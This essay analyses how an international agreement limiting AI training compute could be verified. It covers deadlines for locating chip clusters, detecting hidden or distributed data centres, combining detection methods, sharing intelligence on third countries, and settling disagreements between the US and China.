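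Scher and colleagues propose that authorities locate the largest clusters first, finding those above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. On their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100e need about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 100 need 117 days, so the deadlines fall just before the smallest clusters in each group could finish a banned run. But a cluster of 9,000 H100e would need only 1.3 days and could complete seven banned runs before the day 10 deadline. The timetable also relies on governments searching their own territory, which a country outside the agreement might not do.

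### Does detection fail first?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the limit is lowered, the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of known and new ones. Inspectors can watch a chip they know about however low the limit is, but a smaller hidden site is harder to find because it needs less cooling, electricity and staff, and resembles a larger number of ordinary buildings.

Hidden data centres would become harder to find over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued, training a model that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 in two years. An agreement would have to lower its limit to keep covering equally capable models, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

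The argument is convincing as engineering, but the paper accepts that legal and sovereignty problems could arise before the technical limits do. In a third country that refuses inspections, monitoring known chips may fail first. A data centre in Johor could be public knowledge, and inspectors might still have no right to check which models are being trained there.

Deliberate concealment is another uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten think a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They also say concealment needs more research, so their argument doesn't establish a size above which a determined government couldn't hide a site.

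### Would several methods together do better?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) makes the main argument against this pessimism. It argues that no single method is foolproof, but several methods with different weaknesses can compensate for one another.

Combining several detection methods can greatly raise the chance of finding a hidden data centre. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of noticing a site, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 88%. But all three may work less well on smaller sites. If each chance fell to 10%, the combined chance would be only 27%. In practice, the methods are also not fully independent, because a small site with few staff is likely to have a small electricity connection and unremarkable cooling too.

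Combining methods is perhaps more useful for narrowing a search. Suppose 20,000 buildings could hold a hidden cluster, and satellite images and trade records each wrongly flag 2% of them. Either method alone would leave about 400 false leads to investigate. If their errors were unrelated, only about eight buildings would be wrongly flagged by both.

Someone would then have to look inside those eight buildings. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and public information to work especially well alongside inspections of suspect sites. A host that refused inspections would therefore prevent inspectors from confirming their suspicions.

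Scher and Thiergart raise a harder case, in which 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each train one model together. Each site would draw only about 6 MW, and Scher and Thiergart think a government that had the chips could probably hide them. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement, is more optimistic. It concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. This view has some merit, because 20 sites need more workers and equipment than one, and a single informant could expose several of them. But MIRI is also calling for worldwide cooperation, and without it the searchers would lose many of the records and inspections that could connect the sites.

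### Sharing findings about a third country

American and Chinese intelligence agencies would both look for hidden sites, but neither would want to reveal how it had found one. Sharing a satellite photograph can show how good the satellite is, and sharing a copied document can identify the person who leaked it.

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets up an Information Consolidation division to receive such material and keep it confidential. As a precedent, they cite the "third party rule" between intelligence services, under which a service that receives a secret can't pass it on without the sender's permission. They also note that governments have given the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite images and documents, including some about Iran's undeclared enrichment work.

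But the draft requires its technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives. Anything the CIA sent to that body would therefore reach Beijing. Each government would probably share only what it was willing to show the other, unless negotiators changed this rule.

The United States and China could avoid much of the problem by sharing a suspected site's location instead of the original evidence. If an informant told the United States about a warehouse in a third country, American officials could give China the coordinates and a commercial satellite image. China could then check the site with its own satellites and agents. Alternatively, each government could give a neutral office a sealed list of suspected sites. The office would announce only the sites on both lists, so neither side would learn what else the other suspected. A match would justify asking the host for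 an explanation, though both governments could have been misled by the same public report.

### If the two governments disagree

The draft lets either government block an inspection, so a building would not be inspected if the United States thought it contained 8,000 H100e and China thought it was a cold store. Each government could keep investigating separately and might eventually act alone.

When one member accuses another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. That is quick for diplomacy, but 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP before the explanation was due.

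Better sensors would settle some disagreements, but each government would still have to decide how much doubt to tolerate. War on the Rocks compares this to the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections could provide reassurance but also allow spying, and the number each side proposed was a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept. The two sides failed to agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

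For AI, the two governments could agree in advance on what evidence would be enough to act. For example, a satellite image and an unexplained delivery of servers might automatically trigger a joint request to the host, which neither government could block. They would still have to decide together what to do if the host refused.
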